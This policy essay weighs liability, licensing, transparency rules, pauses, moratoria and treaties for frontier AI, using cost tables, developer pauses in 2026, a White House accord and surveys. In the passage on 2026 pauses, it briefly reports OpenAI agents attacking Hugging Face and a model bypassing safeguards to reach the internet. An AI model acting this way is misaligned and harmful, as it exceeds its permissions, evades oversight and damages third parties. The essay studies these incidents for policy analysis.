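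Amodei's proposed law would include a pause triggered by a rise in capability. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could extend the pause. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

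Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from the group's own forecasting model. They have wide uncertainty and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He would make the wait longer and also limit the computation that companies spend on AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Computation is easier to measure than capability but less closely tied to the danger.

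A moratorium stops development altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. This is a strong form of precaution, and because it also requires public support, proof of safety alone would not end the ban. The statement does not explain how governments would enforce it.

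The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that addresses enforcement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how they are used. People could keep using today's AI applications. The treaty would also restrict dangerous research, because better methods weaken any fixed limit on computation. Ball put algorithmic efficiency gains at roughly 400% a year in 2025. At that rate, developers could get five times as much from the same computation after one year and 25 times as much after two.

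### Shavell's test

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) proposes four criteria for choosing between liability and prior regulation. Liability works better when firms understand the risks and benefits of their work better than officials do, because it leaves the decision to the firm. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm, or would probably never be sued. The fourth criterion, running costs, favors liability because a liability system spends most of its money on cases where somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to supervise every firm, including the careful ones.

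The answers for frontier AI depend on the kind of harm.

| | Ordinary harm | Large harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A chatbot's advice burns a nurse's hands | A cyberattack costs $200 billion | An engineered virus kills millions of people |
| Who knows the risk better? | The developer | The developer knows the model; the government may know more about attackers | Nobody has experience of it |
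| Could the developer pay? | Yes | Only part | No |
| Would anyone sue? | Perhaps, if the loss is worth a lawsuit | Probably, if victims can trace the model | Too late to matter |
| What would each system cost to run? | Reviewing every use in advance would cost far more than lawsuits | Licensing a few developers costs little beside the harm | The same, plus the cost of checking other countries |
| Which does the test favour? | Liability | Both together | Prior restriction |

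The point about information is the most disputed. Weil argues that a regulator deciding how strict to be must estimate the same risks as a jury awarding punitive damages, but earlier and with less evidence. By the time of a trial, a system has failed in a particular way and everyone has learned something from it. This argument is persuasive for the nurse's injury, but it applies to the virus only if a smaller accident comes first, because society can't use what it learns from a catastrophe to prevent that same catastrophe.

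Developers may also know more without making better decisions. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model that would earn $30 million and do $40 million of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $20 million, $35 million, $40 million, $45 million and $60 million. The average estimate is correct, but under strict liability the developer with the lowest estimate still releases its model, because it expects the harm to be less than the earnings.

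Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore require certain precautions from every developer, whatever it thinks of its own model. Weil would rely on an insurer to be more cautious than the developer. But competing insurers could suffer from the same curse unless a single pool covered every developer, as in American nuclear power.

Weil himself describes a case that liability can't cover. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, and Chinese developers learn enough from them to catch up with the leading American companies. OpenAI responds by working faster and less carefully, and its next model injures someone. Meta contributed to the injury, but no court would make it pay. Weil therefore accepts that some direct regulation of open releases may be necessary.

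### What a licence gains and loses

The comparison between strict liability and licensing depends heavily on the size of the harm. In the earlier example, the developer has $5 billion in assets. If a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, strict liability leads the developer to buy only the $10 million safety regime, whereas a licence could require the $200 million regime, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.1%. The table also shows the result if the worst accident would cost only $2 billion. All the figures are calculated from illustrative numbers and are not estimates of real costs.

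| Possible harm | Society's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost with the licence | Effect of the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $10 million + 1% of $200 billion = $2,010 million | $200 million + 0.1% of $200 billion = $400 million | Saves $1,610 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million + 1% of $2 billion = $30 million | $200 million + 0.1% of $2 billion = $202 million | Wastes $172 million |

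Strict liability works in the smaller case because the developer can pay the full $2 billion, so the $10 million regime is cheapest for both the developer and society. The licence is the better rule if the possible harm exceeds about $21 billion.

A regulator may not know which case it faces. If there is a chance q that the harm would be $200 billion, the licence is worthwhile when q × $1,610 million exceeds (1 − q) × $172 million, or when q is above about 9.7%. Under this weak form of precaution, officials need to show that the chance exceeds that threshold, but they do not need to prove that a catastrophe is possible.

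If the review took three months and the model was worth $100 million a month to the public, the delay would add $300 million to the cost of the licence in either case and raise the minimum q to about 26%.

A ban would prevent the expected harm but lose all the model's benefits. In the $200 billion case, a ban is better than strict liability if those benefits are worth less than $2,010 million, but better than the licence only if they are worth less than $400 million. The case for a ban is therefore much weaker if some safety regime can lower the risk to 0.1%, but supporters of a halt doubt that any such regime exists for superintelligence.

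### The dispute over which instrument to rely on

Weil would put liability first. For any given reduction in risk, he expects rules to hold back innovation at least as much as liability does. He thinks officials will make some rules too strict and others too lax, and that developers would adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. But the developer in the licence example has only $5 billion to lose, so it would not expect to pay for all the harm and will not buy the safest regime. Weil relies on insurance or punitive damages to change that, and both require estimates as difficult as the regulator's.

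Weil also rejects nuclear regulation as a model, because officials know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not an arbitrarily capable AI system. This is an objection to prescriptive rules, but it could equally support a ban. He accepts that liability has other limits. A developer might move to a country with weaker courts, a government might take over the most powerful projects, and a private company may be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing its weights.

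Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a way to fill gaps in regulation. Courts can judge new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than to influence one central agency. But a claim can take years to reach judgment, most cases settle first, and judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous or unpredictable.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since become more convinced that regulation is necessary. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he withdrew that argument because such capabilities were emerging, though his view of liability had changed less than his view of the danger.

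Amodei's position on liability, negligence plus regulation, is close to theirs. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. A developer has an obvious interest in preferring negligence to strict liability, though he also opposes the legal protection that some other proposals would give companies like his.

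Mowshowitz agrees that both are necessary but doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain an unwilling company. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. A licensing agency that judged developers by their paperwork could have the same problem.

Ball prefers private certifiers to a central regulator, which he considers too slow and too exposed to politics. He also objects to rules tied to particular models, because developers update models almost weekly and a threshold that covers only frontier developers today will cover many small firms later. He would regulate the company, including its internal models and research practices, whereas AEI would regulate particular applications, such as a medical chatbot. Ball replies that only the developer can do some of the most important work, such as checking the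 training data for security flaws. However, a reckless company can decline to join his certification scheme.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most precautionary restrictions on AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a hospital with good backups is safer whichever model an attacker uses. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies concentrates power and leaves society exposed if one of those companies fails. They also support transparency and incident reporting, which help governments learn what the risks are.

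Resilience works even if monitoring misses a dangerous model. But defenders can be slow to adopt new technology. A hospital that takes five years to replace old software will remain vulnerable to criminals who can use a new model the day it appears. Resilience also works better against hacking, where people can repair flaws and restore files, than against an engineered biological virus.

Supporters of a halt judge the technology differently. Lifland thinks that developers need many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. So he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

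Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong. The two sides might agree on the policy if they agreed on how soon safety methods will be good enough.

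International restrictions are also harder to achieve than national ones. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents a fairly pessimistic outlook for both, though a better one for domestic regulation. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

Developers have restrained themselves several times without a law requiring it. In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds and safeguards, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

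OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes. OpenAI later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

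In September, Anthropic's CEO argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had caused it.

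Anthropic also began an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow.

Estimates of what the delay achieved differ widely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company may lose sales and prestige over six weeks, but its researchers can keep improving their methods while training is paused. Lifland expects more from the 14-day rule, which would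 delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as AI progress accelerated.

Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, that the company alone decides when the pause ends, and that it kept releasing products during the pause. The post also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, which is some reason to believe the delay was real. Evaluators inside the company could provide better evidence if they were allowed to publish the dates.

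These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and stay in business. They are weaker evidence about a mandatory pause, because the companies chose when to stop, for how long, and what to exempt. A law would also bind companies that think the danger is exaggerated, which have the strongest reason to hide a training run or move it abroad. But a company that pauses alone loses ground to every rival, while a law would stop its domestic rivals too. The competitive disadvantage that OpenAI described may therefore overstate how much ground each American company would lose under a national pause, though not how much it would lose to foreign developers.

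Anthropic's February revision is a strong argument against relying on voluntary commitments. The company gave up its unconditional pledge to pause partly because its competitors might not pause, and a law that applied to every American developer would remove part of that problem.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls on dangerous behaviour, a team that makes sure the controls work, and checks by outsiders. On 4 October the president announced an interagency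 Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

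The accord carries no penalties, but it could matter in negligence cases, where courts consider industry custom. If five of the six companies hired a competent auditor and the sixth did not, someone injured by the sixth company's model could cite that as evidence of negligence. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but did not might also face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

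### What experts and the public say they want

Surveys show broad support for safety rules but less agreement about slowing down. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In the resulting report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% of the public and 56% of the experts answered "not far enough".

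In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American technological competition, asked 3,128 adults more directly about the trade-off. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question did not mention bans or specify how much slower development would be.

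In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable. The 64% combines these two groups, and the institute published the survey to support its call for a ban.

Researchers are more divided about how fast AI should progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. All four surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

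### Comparing and combining the instruments

| Instrument | When it acts | Information it needs | Reach over irreversible harm | Cost of an error | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After harm, though the prospect of paying can change behaviour earlier | Proof that the model caused the harm | Weak without insurance or penalties for near misses | Developers may withhold useful models | Needs a defendant with money that a court can reach |
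| Transparency requirement | Before release, at fixed intervals or after an incident | What the developer knows | Indirect, through people who act on the warning | Wasted paperwork, or details that help attackers | Easy to see whether a report exists, hard to see whether it is true |
| Capability monitoring | During development and after release | Accurate tests and deep access | Indirect, unless a result triggers a restriction | A missed danger or a false alarm | Depends on evaluators' access and independence |
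| Private certification | When a developer chooses to join | The certifier's judgment | Limited, because reckless firms can stay out | A lenient certificate can defeat a victim's claim | The government can remove a bad certifier |
| Licence or safety case | Before training or release | An estimate of the risk and of how well safeguards work | Strong if the estimate is right | Lost benefits if too strict, false confidence if too lax | Good for a few large domestic firms, poor abroad |
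| Waiting period or threshold pause | When a model crosses a threshold | A reliable threshold | Buys time but does not remove the danger | Delay with nothing gained | Needs records of internal use |
| National moratorium | Before development | A clear definition of what the law bans | Strong at home, none abroad | Lost benefits, and possibly a lost lead | Large data centres are visible, but efficient methods weaken the limits |
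| Treaty | Before development, in every country that signs | Records of chips and how their owners use them | Strongest if the major powers comply | Lost benefits worldwide, or an advantage for a secret violator | Depends mainly on the United States and China |

Licences and liability complement each other if the licence sets a minimum standard and doesn't protect developers from liability. Suppose a licence required only the $50 million safety regime from the earlier example, and strict liability also applied. If the possible harm was $200 billion, a developer with $40 billion in assets would choose the $200 million regime voluntarily, because it has enough to lose. A developer with $5 billion would stop at the minimum, but even that would cut society's expected cost from $2,010 million to $1,050 million. If the possible harm was only $2 billion, the lower standard would waste $30 million,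 compared with $172 million for the stricter licence. In a second article in 1984, Shavell reached the same general conclusion, that the best regulatory standard is lower when liability also applies than when regulation is used alone.

Monitoring and transparency support every restriction in the table, because an agency needs to know what a model can do before it grants a licence or starts a pause. Requiring permission before release can also encourage disclosure, since it gives developers a reason to investigate a model's dangers and present the results. This partly offsets their fear that the findings will be used against them in lawsuits.

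In other combinations, one part undermines the other. A licence that also serves as a safe harbour weakens liability, which matters most when the agency has set the standard too low. A national pause could fail if security is weak, because a foreign competitor could steal the paused model's weights and continue the work. A pause is most useful when the developer uses the time to work on safeguards, as Anthropic says it is doing, and when someone outside the company can check the result before training resumes.
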